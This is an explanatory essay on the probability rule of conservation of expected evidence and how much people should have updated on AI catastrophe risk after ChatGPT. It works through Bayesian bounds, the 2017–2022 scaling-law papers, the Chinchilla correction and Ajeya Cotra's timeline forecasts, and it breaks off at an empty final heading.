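# Conservation of expected evidence and predictable updating on AI progress

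## The rule that a foreseeable change of mind should already have been made

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory. Under the theorem, a person's confidence in a claim today must equal the average of the confidence levels she might have after seeing the next piece of evidence, weighted by the probability she assigns to each outcome. If she expects, on average, to be more confident of something next year, she should be more confident of it now.

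People have applied this mathematics to one another's opinions about AI. Many people who tried ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in November 2022 became more worried about where AI was heading. Yet by 2020 researchers had published scaling laws, fitted formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, training data or computing power. These formulas described steady improvement. Suppose someone had read and accepted those results and expected language models to get much better soon. She tries ChatGPT, finds it about as good as she would have guessed, and becomes far more afraid that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. It is hard to say what she learned. Whether she made a mistake depends on a few probabilities that she may never have written down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reported in 2023 that something like this had happened to him, in his gut if not in his considered beliefs.

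### The theorem and its proof

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Write P(H) for a person's credence in a hypothesis H, and P(H|E) for her credence in H on the supposition that E is true. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

Someone who learns E, and nothing else, should update her probability for H from P(H) to P(H|E). The size of the update depends on the ratio P(E|H) / P(E), which compares how strongly she would have expected E if H were true with how strongly she expected it without assuming H.

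The theorem follows in two lines. If H is true, then it is true along with E or true without E, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

and since the probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not-E) × P(H|not-E).

The right-hand side is the average of the credence she would have after seeing E and the credence she would have after not seeing E, each weighted by her present probability of that outcome.

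Let H be AI doom, Carlsmith's short term for existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and let E be the arrival of a fluent general-purpose chatbot by the end of 2022. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reader of the scaling results thinks E is 80% likely, and that she would put doom at 12% with E and 2% without it. Her credence in doom today must then be 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%. She cannot coherently say 5% today and keep the other numbers. Even if she would drop to zero without a chatbot, the average would be 9.6%.

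The same reasoning applies to every later step, so a Bayesian's credences form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. The proof covers only what she now thinks she should believe given E. To extend it to what she will in fact believe, she must expect her later self to update properly. This assumption is close to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which says that present credence should match the credence one expects to hold later.

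### Yudkowsky's essay and the witch trials

The mathematics is old and is also called the law of total expectation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it the name used here in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He took his main example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 wrote a book against the way courts tried them. Spee described a procedure that treated opposite facts as proof of guilt. Both fear and calm in prison counted against the accused. So did both a wicked life and a good one, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous.

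The equation rules this out, because P(H) is an average of P(H|E) and P(H|not-E) and so cannot lie below both. If a wicked life raises the probability of witchcraft, a good life has to lower it. A judge who expects either answer to make him more convinced has no reason to ask the question. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who watches a single trial hears only one branch of the argument, which may sound reasonable. Spee saw many trials and could compare the branches. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

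The same test applies to opinions about AI. If a person treats an impressive new model as grounds for alarm, a disappointing one should reassure her, and she should be able to say by how much.

### Direction and size

Yudkowsky sums up the rule as "for every expectation of evidence, there is an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence". The probability of a change of mind multiplied by its size must be the same in both directions, so a person can foresee which way her mind will probably change if the less likely change would be proportionally larger. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a 2019 essay by Abram Demski, another AI researcher, lists as its first mistake the belief that nobody should be able to foresee the direction.

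Carlsmith gives the example of somebody who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. She can be 99% sure that her credence will rise to 100%, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. Her expected credence is therefore 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%, the same as her current credence. She can't move to 100% now in anticipation of the likely rise, because that would ignore the 1% chance that she is wrong. Demski makes the same point with a universal law that one already mostly believes. Each day without a counterexample should add a little confidence, but a single counterexample would reduce that confidence to zero.

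Less extreme cases work the same way. Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023), takes a forecaster who in January 2022 gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. She believes the evidence so far favours Macron, so she should also believe that the next piece probably will. If it does, she might go to 63%; if it doesn't, to 54%. Her expected forecast stays at 60% if the favourable news is twice as likely as the unfavourable. Lewis adds that a person should still update on evidence she expected, unless she was certain of it. The forecaster's 60% already reflected the likelihood of good news for Macron, but she should still raise it when the news arrives. The same applies to anyone who expected progress in AI without being certain of it.

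So a predictable update, one whose direction a person can foresee, breaks the rule only if the average change she foresees is not zero. The reader with the 80% forecast was right to expect to grow more worried, and by her numbers she would go from 10% to 12%. If she rose to 40% instead, she would have to explain the size of the change, since she had expected only its direction.

### Why evidence should favour the truth

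*The principle of predicted improvement*, a 2019 essay by Fernandez, traces an old puzzle to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If a person expects no average change in her credence in any hypothesis, why should she collect evidence? The statistician I. J. Good answered that better information leads to better decisions. Fernandez, with a proof by Mark Sellke, gives an answer that does not depend on decisions. Although the person expects no average change in her credence in any hypothesis she can name, she should expect her credence in whichever hypothesis is true to rise.

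The election shows the difference. Before the newspaper arrives, she thinks it 99% likely that the candidate won, so her credence in the true result is 99% if the candidate won and 1% if the candidate lost, for an expected value of 98.02%. Afterwards it will be 100% in either case, while her expected credence in the candidate's victory stays at 99% throughout.

To prove this in general, let r be the ratio of an observation's probability given H to the probability she assigned it overall. By Bayes' rule, the observation multiplies her credence in H by r. If H is true, the observation is also r times as probable as she thought, so observations that double her credence in H turn up twice as often as she expects. Her average credence after the evidence, in worlds where H is true, is therefore P(H) multiplied by the average of r squared, weighted by her original probabilities for the observations.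 With the same weighting, the average of r is 1. The average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average, so her average credence is at least P(H). In *Posterior Probabilities*, Hart and Rinott (2020) derive a stronger version that covers the whole spread of possible credences as well as their average.

A single observation can still lead a Bayesian away from the truth. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) imagine Alice, who gives 10% to the hypothesis that a die is loaded to show five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. She throws it once. A five would raise her credence to 11.8%, and anything else would lower it to 9.6%. If the die is loaded, there is an 80% chance that the throw will lead her away from the truth, yet her average credence still rises to 10.06%. If the die is fair, the average falls to 9.99%.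 Weighted by her initial credences of 10% and 90%, these two averages come to 10%, as the theorem requires. Francetich and Kreps asked a number of economists and statisticians whether they knew the result in their title, and none did, although Good had published a stronger form in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Someone who thinks AI doom unlikely should therefore expect that, if she is right, the evidence will on average make her less worried. A skeptic who grows steadily more worried has some reason, though not a strong one, to reconsider her initial credence. Weak evidence often points the wrong way, as Alice's die does, and Hart and Rinott add a caution about broad hypotheses. In their example, three possibilities are equally likely and the hypothesis covers two of them. The average credence in the hypothesis rises if we assume only that it is true, but falls from 66.7% to about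 65.7% if we assume that a particular one of the two is true. "Advanced AI will prove dangerous" is a similarly broad hypothesis, and some of the worlds it covers would look reassuring for a long time.

### How far one event can move a credence

The theorem also limits how large an update can be. Suppose a person gave the event E probability q and then sees it happen. Bayes' rule puts her new credence in H at P(H) × P(E|H) / q. Since P(E|H) is itself a probability, it cannot exceed 1, and so

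P(H|E) ≤ P(H) / q.

Seeing E can multiply her credence in any hypothesis by at most 1/q. The more she expected the event, the less it can do.

| Probability she gave the event beforehand | Largest possible multiplication | Highest level a credence of 5% can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 5.6% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 6.25% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 25% | 4 | 20% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% |

One can also read the table from right to left. If a person goes from 5% to 20% on AI doom and attributes the whole change to the arrival of ChatGPT, she can have given that arrival a probability of at most 25%. Even 25% is possible only if she was certain that a world headed for doom would produce such a chatbot by then. If she thought that such a world had a 95% chance of producing one, and gave the chatbot an 80% chance overall, she should move from 5% to about 5.9%.

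The ceiling applies only when E is all that she learned. Anyone who tried ChatGPT learned more than that a fluent chatbot existed, because she also saw particular answers and failures, and perhaps watched colleagues become frightened. All of this together had a tiny probability in advance, and dividing by that probability gives a ceiling too high to be useful. A person who gave "a fluent chatbot" 80% may therefore be right to end above 6.25% if some detail surprised her, but she should be able to say which detail. Averaged over all the forms a fluent chatbot might have taken, her credence in doom afterwards must still be 6.25% or less. So she could have thought in advance that, if a fluent chatbot appeared, she had at most about a 31% chance of ending up at 20% or above (6.25 divided by 20).

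### How likely a large rise is

By a person's own current estimate, the chance that her credence in a claim will ever grow to x times its present level is at most 1/x. This limit applies to every kind of evidence, including kinds she has never imagined.

To see why, call her present credence p, and suppose she stops keeping track when it first reaches x times p. Her last recorded credence still averages p, because stopping early does not change the average, just as a gambler in a fair game cannot make an expected profit by choosing when to leave the table. Let c be the chance that she reaches the higher level. Those cases contribute at least c × x × p to the average, and the other cases contribute zero or more, since no credence is negative. Hence c × x × p ≤ p, and c ≤ 1/x.

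Jean Ville published the general result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) describes it as "quite tight" in practice, so the true chance can come close to the limit. The limit applies to the highest point her credence ever reaches, so she cannot get round it by saying that her alarm was brief.

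A person at 1% on AI doom should think it at most 50% likely that she will ever be at 2%, and at most 10% likely that she will ever be at 10%. Someone at 5% should think it at most 5% likely that she will ever be certain of doom. The limit is strictest for very small credences. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is less than a percentage point, but it is a hundredfold increase, so someone at 0.01% should be at least 99% sure that it will never happen. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone at 99% on doom has 1% on its absence, so she should give at most a 10% chance to ever falling as low as 90%.

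A single large rise proves little, since things with a 10% chance do happen. Thousands of people going from 1% to 10% in the same few months proves little more, because they all saw the same chatbot and read much the same news. Their updates are closer to one draw than to thousands, so a coherent but unlucky crowd would show the same shift.

### Which belief moved, and by whose lights

"Becoming worried about AI" can mean changing your mind about what AI can do, when advanced AI will arrive, or how dangerous it will be. The scaling results were most directly evidence about what AI can do. Someone could accept them fully and still be unsure when advanced AI would arrive or whether powerful systems would be hard to control.

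Suppose that before ChatGPT a person gave 50% to advanced AI arriving by a certain date, and 10% to doom by that date if it did arrive, with no risk otherwise. Her credence in doom by then was therefore 5%. After ChatGPT's release, she concludes that progress is faster than she thought and raises the 50% to 70%. Her credence in doom rises to 7%, though she has not changed her mind about how dangerous the technology is. Even if she became certain that advanced AI would arrive by the date, her credence in doom would only reach 10%. If she now says 30%, the probability she gives to doom if advanced AI arrives must have at least tripled, and a chatbot that arrived on schedule does not obviously explain that increase.

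All the probabilities in these calculations are her own. The rule doesn't determine the correct credence in AI doom, and a person can satisfy it while being badly wrong about the world. An outsider who knows only her initial and final credences can tell very little about whether she followed it. *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi, 2021) proves a strong version of this. Suppose an observer can see the exact beliefs of a large population before and after some evidence, but doesn't know what evidence the people thought possible. Almost nothing he sees could show that they broke Bayes' rule. The main exception is a person who comes to believe something to which she had earlier given zero probability.

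In Molavi's example, everyone starts at 50% on some claim. Later, a quarter of them are at 80% and the rest are certain. Although everyone moved up, they may not have broken the rule. Each person may have given a probability of about 44% to seeing evidence that never came but would have taken her to zero. Her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she thought each was, would then have averaged 50%. She was mistaken about what evidence she was likely to see, but she reasoned correctly from that belief. People who all grew more alarmed after ChatGPT may be in the same position, if they had seriously expected progress to stall.

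Economists have looked for tests that don't need a record of what people expected. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add up the squares of the changes in a person's credence and show that for a Bayesian this total must equal, on average, the reduction in her uncertainty. In predictions by more than three thousand forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical questions, they found that the total was about 20% too large. The test assumes that people are right about how their evidence arises, an assumption Molavi drops. It also works best for detecting people who swing back and forth. Augenblick and Rabin say other tests would be better at detecting a steady drift towards one answer, which is the pattern that critics of the alarm over ChatGPT allege.

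The remaining way to judge an update is to look at what people said beforehand. Suppose two friends try the same chatbot on the same evening and both go from 5% to 20% on AI doom. The first had given such a system a 20% chance of existing by then, so her update is within the limit. The second had given it 80%, so either she learned something besides its existence or her 5% hadn't taken her own forecast into account.

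## What the scaling results showed by the end of 2020

Whether someone in 2020 should have put the chance of a fluent chatbot by the end of 2022 at 20% or 80% depends partly on what researchers had already published. Four papers matter most. A team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published one in December 2017, and researchers at OpenAI published the other three between January and October 2020. All four reported that models' errors fell along smooth curves as researchers used more data, larger networks or more computing power. They mostly measured prediction errors, so readers had to infer for themselves what the curves implied about chatbots.

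### Training loss and power laws

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 100%, about 0.69 for 50%, 2.3 for 10% and 4.6 for 1%. The average loss over a large body of text is called the cross-entropy loss and is measured in nats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this average. The average can't fall to zero, because the next token can't always be predicted with certainty from the text before it.

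In a power law, the loss L depends on some resource x, such as the amount of data, in this way:

L = (K / x)^α

Here K is a constant and α is the exponent. Multiplying x by ten multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^−α, at every point on the curve. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate. If the exponent is small, the line is shallow, and reducing the loss by a given factor requires a large increase in x.

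### From Baidu's learning curves to OpenAI's formulas

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error changed with the amount of training data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They split each training set into subsets, each roughly twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model on each subset, which took about 50 years of processor time in total. Error followed a power law in every field, but it fell much more slowly than theory suggested. The measured exponents were usually between 0.07 and 0.35, while most theoretical work gave 0.5 or 1.

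Language had the shallowest lines. The exponent was about 0.066 for models that predicted words and 0.094 for those that predicted single characters. For the word models, halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data. Two quite different network designs had almost the same exponent on words, so a better design lowered the line without making it steeper. When the larger language models drifted above the line, the team suspected poor settings, and better ones usually closed much of the gap. The curve therefore describes what well-tuned models achieve.

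In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made similar measurements for the transformer, the network design behind OpenAI's GPT models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate law for each resource that applies when the others are plentiful.

| Resource | Fitted exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase on the loss |
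|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% lower |
| Computing power, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 11% lower |

The law for computing power held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the top of their range, but they knew it had to come, and they had no theory of when their laws could be trusted. They had also found that two of the laws would eventually contradict each other. Their recipe for using computing power efficiently put most of it into larger models and added data only slowly. With enough computing power, the law for computing power predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed, so at least one had to fail. They estimated that the two predictions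 would cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), with a trillion parameters and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later, took about 3,600 petaflop-days to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. So a careful reader of the January paper had a specific reason to suspect that the line might bend soon after GPT-3.

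### How much a thousand times more computing power lowers the loss

With an exponent of 0.05, using ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, a fall of 11%. Using a thousand times as much cuts the loss by 29%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. The table applies this to a model that starts at a loss of 2 nats per token, a round number chosen for the example. The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next token.

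| Computing power | Loss in nats per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 10× | 1.78 | 16.8% |
| 1,000× | 1.42 | 24.3% |
| 1,000,000× | 1.00 | 36.7% |

Kaplan and colleagues said that returns diminish with scale, but small gains per token add up over a passage. After the thousandfold increase, the model's loss is 0.58 nats lower per token, or about 58 nats lower over a paragraph of 100 tokens, so it assigns the true paragraph about 10^25 times the probability it did before. A reader in 2020 could describe the same improvement as a 29% reduction in loss or a 10^25-fold increase in probability, but could not tell from either number whether the model could now draft a contract.

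### Skills by model size in GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the extrapolation in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The largest, GPT-3, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the January paper. The loss stayed on the power law for two more orders of magnitude of computing power, with at most a slight departure. This was better evidence for the law than the original fit, because the law had been stated before these results.

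Most of the paper concerns few-shot learning. The researchers put a task description and some solved examples, usually 10 to 100, into the model's input and then asked for the next answer, without training the model further. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tasks.

| Parameters | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Two-digit addition | Removing stray symbols from a word | Restoring a word spelled backwards |
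|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100.0 | 67.2 | 0.4 |

Trivia scores rose with each increase in model size, much as the loss fell. Addition scores barely changed across the first four models, then rose from 12% to 56% when the model doubled in size to 13 billion parameters. The last step in the table is a thirteenfold increase in size, so the final jumps look more abrupt than they would with models in between, but that doesn't explain the earlier jump in addition. Models of every size failed at reversing words. Someone who knew only each model's loss could not have told which of these patterns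 a given task would follow.

Even a single model, with a single loss, scored differently depending on how many examples it was given. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 15% of the additions with no examples, 73% with one, and 56% with fifty. Memorization explains little of GPT-3's arithmetic, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17.

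Average scores can rise steadily even when individual skills appear suddenly, as long as the skills appear at different model sizes. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, reproduced OpenAI's chart of average accuracy on 42 benchmarks, which rises with model size. It also called GPT-3's ability to do tasks from a few examples surprising, and noted that the much smaller GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability. Kaplan and colleagues had given a similar warning about the loss in January 2020, comparing it to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which technologies are behind it.

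In 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT, researchers already had direct evidence that a language model could write a short piece of convincing prose. Brown and colleagues showed groups of about 80 Americans news articles of around 200 words and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. People were right 76% of the time about the smallest model's articles and 52% of the time about GPT-3's, where guessing would give 50%. The same paper reported that GPT-3 lost coherence in longer texts, contradicted itself and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

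### The same curves for images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. With only minor changes to the design, the loss fell smoothly in every case. For language, they listed exponents of 0.070 for model size and 0.048 for computing power, close to the January figures. Most of the other exponents were larger, up to 0.19 for computing power on very small images.

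Their formula has an extra term:

L = L∞ + (K / x)^α

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the data. Only the rest of the loss can shrink, so the percentage fall in total loss understates what a model has learned. If, hypothetically, 1 of the 2 nats in the earlier example were irreducible, the fall from 2 to 1.42 would be 58% of the possible improvement. Henighan and colleagues could estimate L∞ for images but not for language, even with data from the largest models, so nobody knew how much of the language loss was left to remove.

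Researchers also tested whether the last small reductions in loss were useful. They took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify images. Classification errors kept falling along a power law as the models grew, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had nearly reached its floor. Much of the useful information seemed to lie in those last small reductions. On mathematics problems harder than those in the training set, models of different sizes did about equally well if their training loss was equal. Larger models did better only because their training loss was lower.

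### From the curves to a chatbot

By the end of 2020, a reader could say with confidence that a larger transformer trained on more text would predict text better, and roughly how much better. That confidence was strongest for models about ten times the scale of GPT-3 and weaker for larger ones.

Expecting ChatGPT required several further beliefs. Using invented numbers again, suppose she gave 95% to the curve holding for another factor of ten. Given that, she gave 80% to some company paying for such a model and releasing it by the end of 2022, and 70% to the lower loss producing conversation that ordinary people would find impressive. Her probability for ChatGPT was then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%, so she gave it little better than even odds even though she accepted the scaling results almost completely. Under the ceiling on updates, its arrival could multiply her credence in any hypothesis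 by up to 1.9, compared with 1.25 for someone who had said 80%.

Given the news-article experiment, she would have had trouble defending a much lower figure for fluent prose. It was less clear whether fluent models would also be reliable enough, and follow instructions well enough, to make a product. The scaling papers measured models that continue a text, and such a model may answer a question with more questions. Brown and colleagues wrote that useful systems such as virtual assistants "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions". They suggested learning the training objective from people and adding reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good outputs. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with human feedback of this kind. She could not have predicted from a loss curve how much this training would help or how it would feel to talk to the result.

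The curves also didn't show when anything would happen, since their horizontal axis was computing power, not years. Predicting a date required assumptions about budgets, hardware prices and the computing power that a given ability needs. The researcher Ajeya Cotra tried to supply these assumptions in a long 2020 forecast.

The GPT-3 paper discusses the dangers of misuse, such as disinformation and phishing, and of bias against groups of people. None of the four papers measured whether a more capable system would pursue aims its makers had not intended, or whether its makers could correct it if it did.

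### Scaling as a reason to expect much more

The optimistic reading is now commonly called the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger networks with more data and computing power will keep gaining abilities without much need for new ideas. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, published an essay called *The Scaling Hypothesis* in May 2020, and later theoretical work, including *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), cites it alongside OpenAI's papers.

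The published results supported this view. One network design had worked on text, images, video and mathematics. The loss for language had not levelled off at any model size tried. GPT-3 could do things nobody had specifically trained it to do, and smaller versions mostly couldn't. A model that lacked some skill might therefore just be too small. Henighan and colleagues suggested that many capabilities might lie on a spectrum, with more becoming available as models grow. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion among researchers, several participants expected the trends to continue for models much larger than GPT-3.

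LAMBADA, a benchmark on which a model must supply the last word of a passage, provided a small test of the two sides' views. Critics had pointed out that doubling the size of a leading model had raised its score by only 1.5 points, and had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous record by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them. The gain without examples favours scale. Part of the gain with examples came from the format, since the examples made it clear that the answer should be exactly one word. But only the larger models could make good use of that hint, and the same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

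Still, GPT-3's developers did not fully accept the hypothesis. They thought that scaling pure prediction was likely to hit limits, and might already be doing so, because the training objective treats every token as equally important and a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world. In 2020, a reader who put substantial probability on stagnation could cite the people who had built the largest model.

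### Scaling as a reason to expect a slowdown

Other people accepted the curves but doubted that anyone could afford to keep scaling. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. One participant in the debates later recalled hearing at least a few people, between roughly 2018 and 2021, extend this trend to training runs costing about a trillion dollars by 2025. They reasoned that nobody could pay that, so growth would have to stop. An "AI winter" of reduced interest and investment would follow unless someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, before the money ran out.

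A recollection written after ChatGPT's release is weak evidence of how many people believed this, but the arithmetic is sound. If training compute doubles every 3.4 months, it grows about 11.5-fold a year, or 27-million-fold in seven years. Even if computing became 27 times cheaper over those seven years, a trend that began with a $1 million training run in 2018 would require a $1 trillion run in 2025. By Kaplan's law, that increase in compute would cut the loss by somewhat more than half.

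But the estimate of the trend was probably wrong. The same participant put the true doubling time at roughly 6 to 10 months, which implies an increase of about 340-fold to 16,000-fold over seven years. On the slower trend, models improve less each year, but companies can afford to keep scaling for much longer. The argument that unaffordable growth would lead to an AI winter was also weak, because a company that can't multiply its budget by ten may still be able to double it, and existing models remain useful when the next one is late.

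This argument does little to justify surprise at ChatGPT. Anyone who expected the 3.4-month doubling trend to last until 2025 should have expected the largest runs of 2022 to use about 18,000 times the computing power of those in 2018, and to produce impressive systems before the money ran out. The argument did give people a reason to be surprised by continued progress after 2025. It concerned the timing of advanced AI, not its danger.

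### The 2022 correction

The 2020 formulas were wrong about how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) reported results from more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. According to that paper, the Kaplan paper recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training set 1.8 times larger whenever computing power rose tenfold. The new results showed that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Over a thousandfold increase in computing power, the older recipe gives a model 166 times larger with less than six times the data, while the newer one multiplies both by about 32.

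The error came largely from the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate is the size of the adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters, and researchers normally reduce it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule and one number of training tokens for all their models, and treated the loss partway through a run as the final loss of a shorter run. A run planned to be that short would have finished reducing its learning rate by then and reached a lower loss. Overestimating the loss of shorter runs contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend curves slightly at larger sizes.

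They arrived at equal growth in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any training run reached at each level of computing power; they fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model within each; and they fitted a formula to all the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss of an ideal model. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite training data. Using all the extra compute to increase N shrinks one of these terms and leaves the other almost unchanged. The best model size was proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 under the three methods, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found 0.73.

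Then they tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of computing power as training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, with a gain of more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. It was also much cheaper to run, which matters for a chatbot with millions of users.

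The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher used one or two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By that rule, GPT-3's training budget would have been better spent on about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The rule minimises the loss for a given training budget, but developers often train small models for longer than the rule implies because these are cheaper to use.

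The correction also removed most of the reason to expect a bend near the size of GPT-3. Kaplan's laws for data and computing power conflicted because the old recipe added data so slowly. If data grow with the square root of computing power, the January paper's data exponent of 0.095 allows the loss to fall with an exponent of about 0.0475. That is almost the 0.05 predicted by the law for computing power, so the two laws would conflict only at a much larger scale.

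It is hard to put a single number on how much of the later progress the 2020 papers missed, because loss formulas don't cover the human feedback used to train ChatGPT. The papers correctly predicted that the loss would keep falling, but they clearly underestimated what a given amount of computing power could achieve. Some of the surprise at language models in 2022 was therefore reasonable even for people who had followed the scaling results closely, if they had stopped reading before March 2022.

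## Predictions written down before ChatGPT, and how they turned out

The scaling curves were public by the end of 2020, but informed people may not have expected what came next. Some of them wrote down dates and probabilities before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Those forecasts are better evidence of what they expected than their later memories. Most concern the date of advanced AI or scores on particular tests, and hardly any concern danger.

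### From computing power to a date

The best-known forecast of the period came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In September 2020 she posted a draft report on when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI". In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To make the definition measurable, she required economic growth to become ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

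Cotra's method compared the computing power transformative AI would need with the computing power developers would have. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody knew how many transformative AI would take, so Cotra based her estimates on biology, and her report became known as "Bio Anchors". Some of the estimates, or anchors, started from the computing done by a human brain and assumed different lengths for the tasks a network of that size would have to train on. Another started from the total computing done by animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution.

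She then projected three trends: how much developers would spend on a training run, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing needed for a given result. Multiplied together, they give the growth of "effective compute". If that growth were constant, the wait in years would be

T = log(R / C) / log(g)

where R is the computing power needed with 2020 methods, C is the computing power of the largest training run in 2020, and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Because R was a distribution, the answer was one too. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the results as about an 8% chance that the necessary computing power would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's own median arrival date, the date by which she thought transformative AI as likely as not, was about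 2050.

Cotra took the scaling results as seriously as almost anyone. She thought there was an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough to produce a transformative model, given a large but not astronomical amount of computing power. Yet her median estimate for its arrival was still 30 years away. A person could accept the scaling results, expect impressive language models, and have no reason to think that advanced AI was close.

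### Cotra's revision of August 2022

About four months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and now gave 15% to its arrival by 2030. Her odds for 2036 rose from 0.18 to 0.54. As she noted, this means that everything she had seen and thought since 2020 had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

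She said these changes came mostly from thinking more and talking to people, rather than from the news. The most important was that she lowered the bar for what an AI system would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. She also decided that the first such systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so cheaper forms of training seemed more likely to be enough. And she corrected her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, which had been off by nearly a factor of ten.

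The continued success of scaling was low on her list. Deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022, but she had already assumed it probably wouldn't, so its progress made her only modestly more confident. Someone who is already 80% confident can rise by at most 20 percentage points.

Cotra also listed pressures that might have distorted her numbers. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, so she had an incentive to update too slowly. Other pressures might have pushed her toward earlier dates. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years people had told her that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. Those critics came from a small circle, and most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said her dates were too early.

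### Which of her numbers were wrong

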